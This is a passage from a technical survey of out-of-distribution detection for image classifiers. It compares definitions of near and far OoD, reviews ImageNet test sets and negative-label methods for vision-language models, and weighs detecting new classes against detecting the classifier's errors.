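A CIFAR-10 classifier can never satisfy the second condition, because its most probable label is always one of the ten classes in $\mathcal{S}$. For the pickup, that label may well be "truck". The first condition has a related problem. If a classifier mistakes the sketch for a dog, the sketch fails the test even though it still shows a cat.

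The $p(y \mid x)$ in these definitions must therefore come from a source outside the classifier that can identify the true class, even if that class was absent from training, such as a person or a network trained on many more classes. To generate such images automatically, Mukhoti and colleagues instead use measurements from trained networks, so in practice their test sets do depend on models.

The outside judge also has to decide what each class includes. A judge who knows how CIFAR-10 was assembled will exclude the pickup from "truck", but one who has only the ten class names could reasonably include it. The conditions also treat semantic similarity as a yes-or-no question. Once the judge has excluded the pickup, it counts as just as "different in meaning" as the house number, and only its appearance makes it near.

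Appearance has no natural cut-off either. Black-and-white photographs, detailed paintings and cartoons fall between a photograph of a cat and a pencil sketch of one, and the scheme doesn't set the point at which they become shifted. How far an image seems from the training data can also depend on the measure. A house number falls well within the training data on the simple pixel statistics that misled the generative models, although a person would say it looks nothing like a frog or a ship.

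### What the classifier has learned to distinguish

Long, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that a network trained to separate dogs from trucks lacks the information needed to detect a new dog breed as OoD, because its training didn't require it to learn the differences between breeds.

In the simplest version of their theory, each image is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the images of class $i$ form a round Gaussian cloud with centre $\mu_i$. The Semantic Difference Space contains the directions in which the centres of the $k$ classes differ:

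$$\mathcal{S}_{diff} = \text{span}(\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}).$$

The covariate space contains every direction at right angles to the Semantic Difference Space. With ten classes, the Semantic Difference Space has at most nine dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight. If every class has the same average brightness, for example, brightness does not help tell them apart. Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about training, the weights shrink to zero in every direction in which the classes have the same average. The output then depends only on the image's position within the Semantic Difference Space. If an OoD class has the same centre as an ID class within that space, the classifier produces the same distribution of outputs for both, however much they differ outside it, and a detector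 that uses these outputs can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

They checked this with artificial data in four dimensions. The four ID classes differed only in the first two dimensions. When the OoD class differed from an ID class only in the last two, the MSP's AUROC was between 50.5% and 51.6%. When it also differed in the first two, the AUROC was between 78.4% and 79.5%.

For non-linear networks, they define the space as those inputs on which the true label depends. Training then limits how strongly the output $f$ can respond to any other input $c_j$:

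$$\left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j} \right| \leq \frac{4\,\epsilon}{p_m \, P \, k_L \, (b-a)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the average loss and $b - a$ is the range over which $c_j$ varies. The other terms are constants: the minimum probability density of $c_j$, the total probability of the region considered, and a factor that depends on the loss function. As the loss approaches zero, so does the response to $c_j$.

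This proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that the slope is constant within the region. Long and colleagues call it a conceptual extension rather than a full account of deep networks. The independence assumption is doubtful for photographs. Deer and forests, for example, tend to appear together, so a network can lower its loss by using the background.

### Testing the idea with different labels

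Long and colleagues then built two test sets in which they could change the training labels without changing the OoD images. The first uses DomainNet, which contains images of the same kinds of object in six styles. They trained one ResNet-50 to recognize 300 kinds of object and another to recognize five styles, whatever the object. The OoD images showed either 50 new kinds of object in the familiar styles or familiar objects in the remaining style, such as the rough drawings of Quickdraw.

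The second test set uses ImageNet's many dog breeds. One ResNet-50 learned 100 breeds as separate classes. The other learned a single "dog" class that combined all 100 breeds, along with 99 classes of other things. The OoD images came from either 26 new breeds or 20 new classes that weren't dogs.

| Training classes | OoD images | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kinds of object | New objects | 75.1% |
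| 5 styles | New objects | 51.4% |
| 300 kinds of object | New style (Quickdraw) | 80.4% |
| 5 styles | New style (Quickdraw) | 94.8% |
| 100 breeds | New breeds | 74.0% |
| "Dog" and 99 other classes | New breeds | 51.4% |
| 100 breeds | New classes other than dogs | 95.2% |
| "Dog" and 99 other classes | New classes other than dogs | 81.1% |

The results for new breeds fit the theory well, as none of the 15 detectors tested could make up for the missing breed labels. With the single "dog" class, all of them scored between 50.0% and 53.0%. With separate breeds, 14 scored between 69.3% and 76.5%, and the other scored 58.9%.

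A network trained only on dog breeds was also better at rejecting images of other things than one trained on a variety of objects. Long and colleagues explain that such images are easy to separate from dogs because they contain no features of any breed. They suggest this is why detectors do so well on far OoD in general.

The result for Quickdraw fits less well. A network trained to recognize objects in any style should ignore style, so the AUROC should have been near 50%, but it was 80.4%. When Clipart was the new style, it was 53.0%. The difference probably arose because Quickdraw's rough drawings lacked features that the networks used to recognize objects, as their accuracy was only 14.5% on Quickdraw, compared with 61.7% on Clipart. Long and colleagues conclude that a change of style can itself fall within the Semantic Difference Space.

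That is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting results. Nobody could have predicted from the list of 300 objects that Quickdraw would be detectable and Clipart wouldn't. Similarly, a CIFAR-10 classifier might flag the sketch of a cat if it relies on fur and colour, but not if it relies on outlines.

### Does the test set matter more than the detector?

Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of OoD setting affects the results more than the choice of detector. They also compared ten post-hoc detectors on existing test sets using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The average AUROC was 91% on iNaturalist plants and 58% on ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs of the ImageNet-1k classes.

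This 33-point gap exaggerates the effect of the test set, because ImageNet-V2 contains familiar objects and a detector of new classes should score about 50% on it. Among the five sets meant to contain new classes, SSB-hard had the lowest average, 71%, which is 20 points below the average for iNaturalist plants. The best and worst detectors were between 9 and 15 points apart on each of these five sets. The set therefore mattered more than the detector, but a 15-point difference is still large for anyone choosing a detector.

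The OOD Separability Probe is a proposed way to measure whether a test set is reasonable. A linear classifier is trained on the frozen network's features to tell half of the OoD images from an equal number of ID images. The classifier's AUROC is called the separability. A very high value suggests that the test may be too easy, and a low value suggests that the network may lack the information to pass it.

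Separability was only 66.5% for ImageNet-V2, compared with 96.8% for SSB-hard and 93.6% for NINCO. The best detector scored 77.2% on SSB-hard and 85.2% on NINCO, so it did worse on the more separable of the two. Long and colleagues take the wide gap between separability and detector score on SSB-hard as a sign that better detectors are possible. However, the probe learns from labelled OoD images, which no ordinary detector does. It can also use any direction in the features, including those that don't affect the classifier's output, so high separability doesn't prove that the difference lies in the Semantic Difference Space as the theory defines it.

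### Comparing the definitions

The pickup truck is the most useful of the three images for comparing the definitions, because it is a borderline case.

| Basis of the definition | Does it depend on a model? | How can it be measured? | Is the pickup OoD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Yes, on the detector or, for the CLP, on a separate ensemble | AUROC or CLP | Assumed in advance; the CLP then makes it near |
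| Labels | No, but it depends on the hierarchy | Steps between classes | Arguably not, since it is a kind of truck |
| Appearance and meaning | Not in principle, but usually once somebody measures similarity | Human judgement or trained networks | Yes, and near, if the judge excludes pickups from "truck" |
| Learned differences | Yes, on the classifier under test | A linear probe with labelled OoD images | Not settled; the probe tests only whether the network can separate it |

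The two-axis scheme is the best of the four for naming kinds of test image, because its categories don't change when someone trains a better detector. But it needs a judge and a clear description of each class. The pickup falls outside "truck" because a written rule limits that class to large trucks, and no measurement can replace that rule.

The CLP and the probe are more useful as additional measurements. They can show that two test sets with the same name differ greatly in difficulty, or that a single set, such as CIFAR-100, mixes near and far classes. Neither gives a natural boundary between near and far. Long and colleagues have also built a benchmark, IS-OOD, that grades images by degree of shift.

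A classifier's ability to detect a sample is a poor basis for deciding whether the sample counts as OoD. Long and colleagues consider it inappropriate to test a CIFAR-10 classifier on an unseen breed of dog, because it never learned to distinguish breeds. That is fair when the aim is to compare detectors, and CIFAR-10's single "dog" class arguably includes every breed anyway. But a classifier of edible mushrooms might combine several safe species in one class. If a poisonous species looks much like them, the network may not have learned any feature that separates it from the safe ones, yet the user still needs it rejected. An AUROC of 50% on such images would be a reason to retrain the classifier with finer labels, and the images should stay in the test.

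## How hard are near-OoD test sets made of real photographs?

A near-OoD photograph looks like the training images but shows none of the training classes. Random images from another dataset rarely meet both conditions, so builders of hard tests have to search for suitable ones, and each search method favours certain images. For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, builders have selected images using a classifier's mistakes, a class hierarchy, difficulty for the model under test, and labelling errors in ImageNet itself.

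### Images that fooled a ResNet-50

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O from the full ImageNet collection, which includes ImageNet-1k. They removed the ImageNet-1k classes and kept the images that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 clear photographs from these by hand. For example, ImageNet-O contains a T. rex that looks similar to the triceratops class in ImageNet-1k.

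One test image in six is OoD, so guessing gives an AUPR-Out of 16.67%. The ResNet-50 scored 16.2% with the MSP, which was almost inevitable because the images were chosen from those it gets wrong. The results for networks not used in the selection are more informative, and these were also poor. The deeper ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 24.8%. The images therefore reveal weaknesses that many networks share.

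They still seem to be hardest for the network that chose them. Rozumnyi and colleagues later tested eight classifiers on eleven older OoD sets. By FPR@95, ImageNet-O was the second hardest of the eleven for ResNet-50, but only between fifth and seventh hardest for the other seven classifiers. Contamination explains part of this, since it keeps the error rates of strong classifiers high on some of the other sets. (On the cleaned samples, ImageNet-O was fourth hardest for the strongest classifier.)

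Selecting by confidence also tends to collect contaminated images. Suppose 5% of 10,000 candidates show an ImageNet-1k object that their labels don't mention. If the network is confident about 60% of these and 5% of the rest, 300 contaminated images and 475 true OoD images pass the filter, so contamination rises from 5% to 39%. People then have to find and remove the contaminated images by hand. Hendrycks, Zhao and their colleagues had graduate students memorize the class list for this check, yet Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in about a fifth of the images they sampled.

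### Classes chosen by hierarchy or by difficulty

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) of Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, avoids relying on one network's errors. For each candidate class $u$ outside ImageNet-1k, they added up the path lengths to all the training classes in the WordNet hierarchy:

$$D(u) = \sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u, c).$$

They then sorted the candidates by this total and took 1,000 classes as "easy" (far) and 1,000 as "hard" (near). With a ResNet-50 and MaxLogit, the AUROC was 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. Increasing the number of random unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 had much less effect, lowering the AUROC by about 0.6 points.

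The total distance is an odd measure of nearness, because a class can cause confusion if it is close to just one training class. Suppose class A is two steps from one training class and 14 steps from the other 999, while class B is ten steps from all 1,000. The totals are 13,988 and 10,000, so B counts as nearer, although only A is close to a training class. The method also relies on WordNet distance, which Brust and Denzler found to be only weakly related to appearance.

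SSB has three smaller parts, on birds, cars and aircraft, which use visible attributes instead. The bird dataset has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues trained on 100 species and graded the others by how many attributes they share with a known species. MaxLogit scored 88.3% on the easy birds and 79.3% on the harder ones. Grading by shared attributes comes closer to the intended meaning of "near", but few datasets have such detailed annotations.

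Contamination from labelling errors nearly hides the difference in difficulty between the two ImageNet sets, SSB-easy and SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in a large share of both, and more often in SSB-easy. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, before and after cleaning. Its best FPR@95 was 30.0% on SSB-easy and 33.1% on SSB-hard with the full sets, and 7.3% and 24.0% with the cleaned samples. The cleaned samples have only 151 and 208 images, but the gap of almost 17 points is far larger than the sampling error, so the hierarchy did find harder classes.

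In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) choose classes by how difficult they are for the model under test. This avoids putting any one network at a special disadvantage, as ImageNet-O does to ResNet-50. But if each model gets its own hard classes, two models are tested on different images, and a difference between their scores may come from the images. This definition of difficulty also has the circularity described earlier.

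### Labelling errors inside ImageNet

All of these sets use images from outside ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead built Fi-ImageNet-1k from mislabelled photographs in the ImageNet-1k validation set. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

They started from ReImageNet, a 2026 project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Its annotators left 2,597 of them unassigned, marking 2,123 as "uncertain" and 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class", without proposing another name. For each of these images, new annotators received:

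- a description by GPT-5.4, a multimodal model from OpenAI
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet-1k classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes with which ReImageNet's annotators had often replaced that original label

In the first stage, two annotators who knew the class list judged every image independently. To call an image OoD, an annotator had to name what it showed and find no ImageNet-1k object anywhere in it. In the second stage, any verdict the two agreed on became final. In the third, another annotator joined them to review the disputed images, and any image on which all three couldn't agree counted as ambiguous.

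| ReImageNet's mark | OoD | ID | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncertain" | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| All | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

The 655 OoD images show 522 different things, and 58% of them are animals. The annotators marked 358 images as fine-grained, meaning that the object is closely related to its original label. Examples include a tayra (a South American mammal) labelled as a weasel and a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. The other 297 include stranger errors, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a pattern of hexagons labelled "honeycomb".

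The OoD and ID images went through the same collection process, so a detector can't gain much from differences in resolution, style or file format, which is an advantage over NINCO.

### How the sets compare

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the test sets using EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight main classifiers on the relabelled validation images. For each test set and metric, the table gives the best result among 21 post-hoc detectors. The "cleaned union" combines the clean samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues made from eleven older sets. ImageNet-OOD is a newer set drawn from ImageNet-21k, and its builders also checked every image for ID objects. COOD comes from Galil and colleagues.

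| OoD set | Images | Best FPR@95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Cleaned union of older sets | 2,715 | 12.2% | 97.4% |
| COOD | 10,350 | 13.8% | 96.6% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

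Even the best detector accepts almost two thirds of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. One badly matched method doesn't explain this, because the detector was chosen after seeing the results, which makes every figure in the table slightly optimistic. Using 22 more classifiers didn't help either. The lowest FPR@95 of any combination was 64.4%, with DINOv3-7B, a network of 6.7 billion parameters pre-trained without labels.

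ImageNet-1K-OOD, an older set that is different from ImageNet-OOD, is harder than Fi-ImageNet-1k by AUROC. The best AUROC on it is 83.3%, and the best FPR@95 is 48.2%. However, nearly a third of its images show ImageNet-1k classes, and on a cleaned sample these values improve to 91.3% and 35.7%.

The 46-point gap between ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k is partly due to how EVA02-L was trained. Its training used labels from ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so it had probably learned to recognize many of the "unknown" classes.

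| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k labels only | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3-7B, pre-trained without labels | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |
| EVA02-L, with ImageNet-21k labels | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |

For ResNet-50, which was not pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the best FPR@95 differs by only 16 percentage points between the two sets. DINOv3-7B does about as well as EVA02-L on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, but its error rate on ImageNet-OOD is twice EVA02-L's. A low error rate on a test set drawn from ImageNet-21k is therefore weak evidence that a network can detect unfamiliar objects, unless its pre-training excluded ImageNet-21k.

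### What makes Fi-ImageNet-1k a special case

Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's original labels, so the set is a good sample of confusing photographs but doesn't represent the images a deployed detector would receive. The 65.0% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of unfamiliar objects that such a detector would accept. The set also contains almost no far-OoD images.

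Some of the difficulty may come from the classifier's training data. ImageNet's training images went through the same process as its validation images and probably contain similar errors. If the rate is also 655 in 50,000, about 17,000 of the 1.28 million training images would be mislabelled. A classifier trained on tayras labelled "weasel" learns to accept tayras, and a post-hoc detector has no information that the label was wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't test this, but retraining a classifier without the mislabelled images would show how much they add to the difficulty.

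The set is large enough to show that it is harder than the others, but too small to rank the leading detectors. With EVA02-L, two versions of the Mahalanobis detector tied at 65.0%, and five other detectors came within two points, which is about one standard error. The set has 655 images of 522 things, so most classes have a single image. The per-class error rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing for NINCO would therefore be meaningless here.

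According to the preprint, there will be a public release once a venue accepts the paper. The photographs have been available for years, but without the list of 655, other researchers can't check the annotators' decisions. On a set this small, a few dozen disputed labels would change the result by several points.

### Giving the model names for other things

Because a vision-language model works from a written list of names, one can also give it names of things that are not training classes. These are called negative labels. In a method called NegLabel, the score is the share of the image's total similarity that goes to the ID names. Each name adds $e^{h(x)^\top t/\tau}$ to this total, where $h(x)$ and $t$ are the vectors of the image and the name, and $\tau$ is the same small constant as before. If the ID names add up to $P(x)$ and the negative labels to $N(x)$, the score is

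$$s(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x) + N(x)}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel", 0.25 to one other ID name and much less to the rest. With $\tau = 0.01$, the model gives "weasel" a probability of 99.3%, so the image looks in-distribution. If the negative label "tayra" is added and has a similarity of 0.33, the difference of 0.03 between it and "weasel" becomes a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, and the score $s(x)$ is 0.05.

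Everything depends on having the right names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists on Fi-ImageNet-1k with eight vision-language models, of which SigLIP2-g did best.

| Negative labels | FPR@95, SigLIP2-g | FPR@95, mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven detectors) | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 names from GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 58.6% |
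| Both lists | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0% | 13.8% |

NegLabel picks the WordNet entries that are least similar to the ID names, so they are unlikely to include a near relative such as the tayra. GPT-5.4 produced the second list. Given each ImageNet-1k class name, it had to list 20 equally specific things that a classifier might confuse with that class. For a German shepherd, a suitable answer would be a Dutch shepherd. These names lowered every model's error rate, but the lowest rate without inside information was still 51.2%.

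The last row of the table shows how well the model's features can separate the classes when it is given the correct OoD names. It is not a detector, because nobody could supply those names without knowing the test set. With them, SigLIP2-g wrongly accepts only 6% of the images, so its features do distinguish most tayras from weasels. It does worse with only the ImageNet-1k list because that list lacks names such as "tayra". Fort and colleagues also found large gains from giving CLIP the OoD names on the CIFAR datasets.

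Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that vocabulary coverage is the limiting factor. This is probably mostly right, but the lists they compare also differ in length. The correct list has 522 names and the generated one has about 19,600. Each unnecessary name gives an image of a real weasel another chance to match something outside the ID list. Such matches lower the scores of ID images, which in turn lowers the threshold. In another experiment, expanding the generated list from 20 names per class to about 74 raised the mean error rate to 60.9%. Adding the 522 correct names to the full generated list would separate the effect of coverage from that of list length.

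Features still matter. With the correct names, the small CLIP-B/16 model accepted 33.6% of the images, more than five times as many as SigLIP2-g.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

An ordinary classifier doesn't have a list of names that one could add to. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on such classifiers have a flaw that better scoring rules can't fix. A detector that uses logits measures how unsure the classifier is about which ID label to choose. A detector that uses features measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Neither quantity is the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

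Detection can fail even in simple cases. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy, but with dogs as the OoD class, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. This fits Long and colleagues' argument about distinctions that training doesn't require.

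Detectors can also mistake ID images for OoD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the ID images, the AUROC of the logit-based scores against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

In their main experiment, they split the errors of the Mahalanobis detector into parts, using four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. For each OoD set, they trained a linear classifier on correctly labelled features of ID and OoD images and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier the oracle and attribute its errors to indistinguishable features.

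They then looked for errors caused by irrelevant features. They combined the ID and OoD features, found the directions in which these vary most, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the best directions for one OoD set were bad for others. With one transformer, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

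So the features contained much of the information, but the detector couldn't use it without knowing which OoD images to expect. That agrees with the result for negative labels, although the networks and methods are quite different.

Both kinds of error fall only slowly as networks get larger. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pre-trained on images from the internet, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. Adding an "other" class helps only when its training examples resemble the test images. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters.

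### Objections to the argument

The oracle's error is an estimate for one layer and one kind of boundary, so it is not as irreducible as Li and colleagues claim. A linear classifier on the last layer of features can miss differences that a curved boundary would detect, and earlier layers may contain details that are missing from the last one. Lee and colleagues greatly improved the Mahalanobis detector's results on SVHN by adding earlier layers and making a small change to each image.

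On the "striped" class of Textures, all the logit-based scores did about as well as guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that classifiers are confident about OoD images, but some of that confidence is probably correct because many of the pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet-1k class.

Vaze and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary classifiers. On small open-set benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across architectures on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for SSB-hard and 0.63 for SSB-easy. After they improved the classifier's training, plain MaxLogit roughly matched the best specialized methods.

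The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers generally detect OoD images better, though the relationship weakens above an accuracy of about 75%, where the pre-training data matters more. An AUROC of 72.8% on SSB-hard is far too low for reliable detection, even allowing for contamination. Training a better classifier is good practical advice, but it can't guarantee that the network learns a distinction that its labels don't require.

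The harder objection concerns what Li and colleagues want instead, which is an estimate of the probability that an image is OoD. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{OoD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OoD})}{p(x)},$$

and the numerator describes images that nobody has specified. Their own one-dimensional example shows how much depends on it. The ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OoD data one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that scores points by their true ID density gets an AUROC of 85.5%. A bad model of the data, with its mean pushed far to the left, does better, at 92.1%, because it simply treats larger values as more suspicious. If the OoD data had a mean of −2 instead, the same bad model would get 7.9%, while the true density would still get 85.5%.

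Negative labels can fill in the missing term, and they carry the same risk. The WordNet list did worse than the GPT-5.4 list on Fi-ImageNet-1k, with a mean FPR@95 of 74.6% against 58.6%. It did better on the iNaturalist plants, which are far from most ImageNet-1k classes, with a mean FPR@95 of 1.2% against 40.4%.

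## Should a detector flag a familiar object that looks different?

A pencil sketch of a dog still shows a dog. Rejecting the sketch helps the user if the classifier labels it "cat", but discards a correct answer if the classifier labels it "dog".

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images and ran a ResNet-34 on them. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. At a factor of 3, a detector that rejects all 10,000 images discards about 5,520 correct answers, while one that accepts them all lets through about 4,480 wrong ones.

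### Three possible targets

Researchers have proposed three targets for a detector. One is to flag any change from the training distribution, another is to accept shifted images of known classes and reject only new classes, and the third is to reject any image the classifier gets wrong. The table applies each target to a classifier that has a class for dogs but none for camels.

| Image and label | Flag any change | Reject only new classes | Reject wrong answers |
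|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "cat" | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Photograph of a camel, any label | Reject | Reject | Reject |

All three targets agree about the camel, so a benchmark that contains only ordinary ID images and new classes hides most of the disagreement.

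The argument for flagging any change in appearance is that such changes often make a classifier much less accurate. In their survey, Yang and colleagues attribute this view to a minority of papers and note that most work on OoD detection concentrates on new classes. The examples listed by Guérin and colleagues include detectors that separate sunny driving scenes from rainy or snowy ones. They object that nobody can say where the change begins. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier is still right four times out of five, so it isn't obvious that those images should count as OoD. Even ordinary test images differ from the training images, and strictly speaking only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

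### Accepting shifted images

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that rejecting shifted images contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalizing beyond the training data. In full-spectrum detection, the in-distribution test images include both ordinary and shifted ones, and only images of new classes count as OoD.

One of their three benchmarks simulates screening chest X-rays for COVID-19. The training images come from one image bank in the Valencia region of Spain, and the shifted images are 375 X-rays from two other sources. A detector should accept the shifted X-rays but reject bone X-rays and CT scans, as well as ordinary photographs and handwritten digits, which serve as far-OoD samples.

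Another benchmark uses a classifier trained on MNIST and counts the house numbers in SVHN as shifted ID images, because they show the same ten digits. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these house numbers are far OoD. The energy score failed on the MNIST benchmark, where the detector accepted images from every group, including objects and scenes.

Yang, Zhou and Liu propose a score called SEM that tries to cancel out style:

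$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the network's final features, which reflect both content and style. $p(x_n)$ is the density of the means and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs, which mostly reflect style. They report that SEM clearly outperformed earlier detectors on all three benchmarks. The subtraction isolates content only if content and style are independent. For photographs, that assumption is as doubtful here as it was in the theory of Long and colleagues.

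### Rejecting wrong answers

Like Jaeger and colleagues, Guérin and colleagues judge a detector, which they call a monitor, by whether it catches the classifier's wrong answers. If $f$ is the classifier and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer, they define the scope of the classifier as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and the monitor should reject everything outside it. They call this out-of-model-scope detection and regard OoD detection as a proxy for it.

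When OoD detection is used as a proxy for detecting misclassified images, it can reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network still labels a cat correctly at a brightness factor of 4, so a monitor that flags any change would reject a correct answer. In another, the network labels a frog "ship", but an ideal OoD detector would accept the image because it is unaltered.

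They tested six detectors with two networks on 27 OoD sets, which covered new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks (small changes made to fool a network). They conclude that very good OoD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on OoD detection doesn't show which one best detects errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best detector depends on what it is meant to detect. Simple probability scores did best at detecting misclassified images, while other types of detector often did best on OoD images.

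*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which adopts the same target, points out that classifiers usually misclassify some of their training images too. Guérin and colleagues found that removing these images before fitting the detector improved it.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also define what a detector should flag in terms of the deployed model, and they include both new classes and changes in appearance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to camera-based aircraft landing, repeats the argument that OoD detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting a model's errors.

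The test labels depend on the classifier, as they do in the scoring that Jaeger and colleagues propose. The target also puts a misclassified dog and a camel in the same category, which doesn't help someone who wants to find new classes.

### Shifted versions of ImageNet

Four test sets supply most of the shifted images for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k. Only ImageNet-C is synthetic.

| Set | How the images differ from ImageNet-1k | Classes |
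|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Other styles, such as paintings and cartoons | 200 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 |

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared set of benchmarks and code, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the first three to build a full-spectrum test. They argue that a detector should accept shifted images because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and because a system that discards every flagged image loses whatever ability its classifier has to handle shifted ones.

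The OoD images are the same as in the standard test, so the two results are directly comparable. The table gives the average AUROC of a ResNet-50 on two near-OoD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. GradNorm bases its score on gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored average for the predicted class. MOS changes the training by sorting the classes into broader groups.

| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Change in points |
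|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | −15.2 |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | −12.6 |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | −10.3 |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | −6.7 |

The ranking of these four detectors reverses completely. Most of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested lost more than ten points, and MOS lost the least.

These averages understate the problem, because nearly half of the ID images in the full-spectrum test are still ordinary ones. The test has 45,000 ordinary images, 10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. AUROC over a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the values for its parts, so if $a$ is the AUROC of the MSP for the shifted images alone,

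$$\frac{45}{95} \times 76.02 + \frac{50}{95} \times a = 60.79,$$

which gives $a \approx 47.1\%$. The MSP is therefore slightly more likely to rate a shifted image of a known class as unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown object.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 54.35% when the shifted images were included, so its accuracy on those images alone must have been about 35%. A detector that met the full-spectrum target perfectly would accept all 50,000 shifted images, including roughly 32,700 that the classifier got wrong. Many of the rejections counted as detector errors are therefore correct warnings that the classifier has misclassified an image, such as a painting or cartoon.

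Improving the classifier helps with both problems. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised accuracy on the full-spectrum ID images to 57.46%. It also raised SHE's near-OoD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best result in this test, but hardly changed its far-OoD result.

### Results with pre-trained models

Zhang and colleagues also compared CLIP and DINOv2, two models pre-trained on very large collections of images, with a vision transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet-1k. CLIP needed no ImageNet training, and they added a linear classifier to DINOv2. In both the standard and the full-spectrum tests, CLIP was clearly better than the transformer on far OoD, but the results on near OoD were mixed. DINOv2 beat the transformer on every OoD test.

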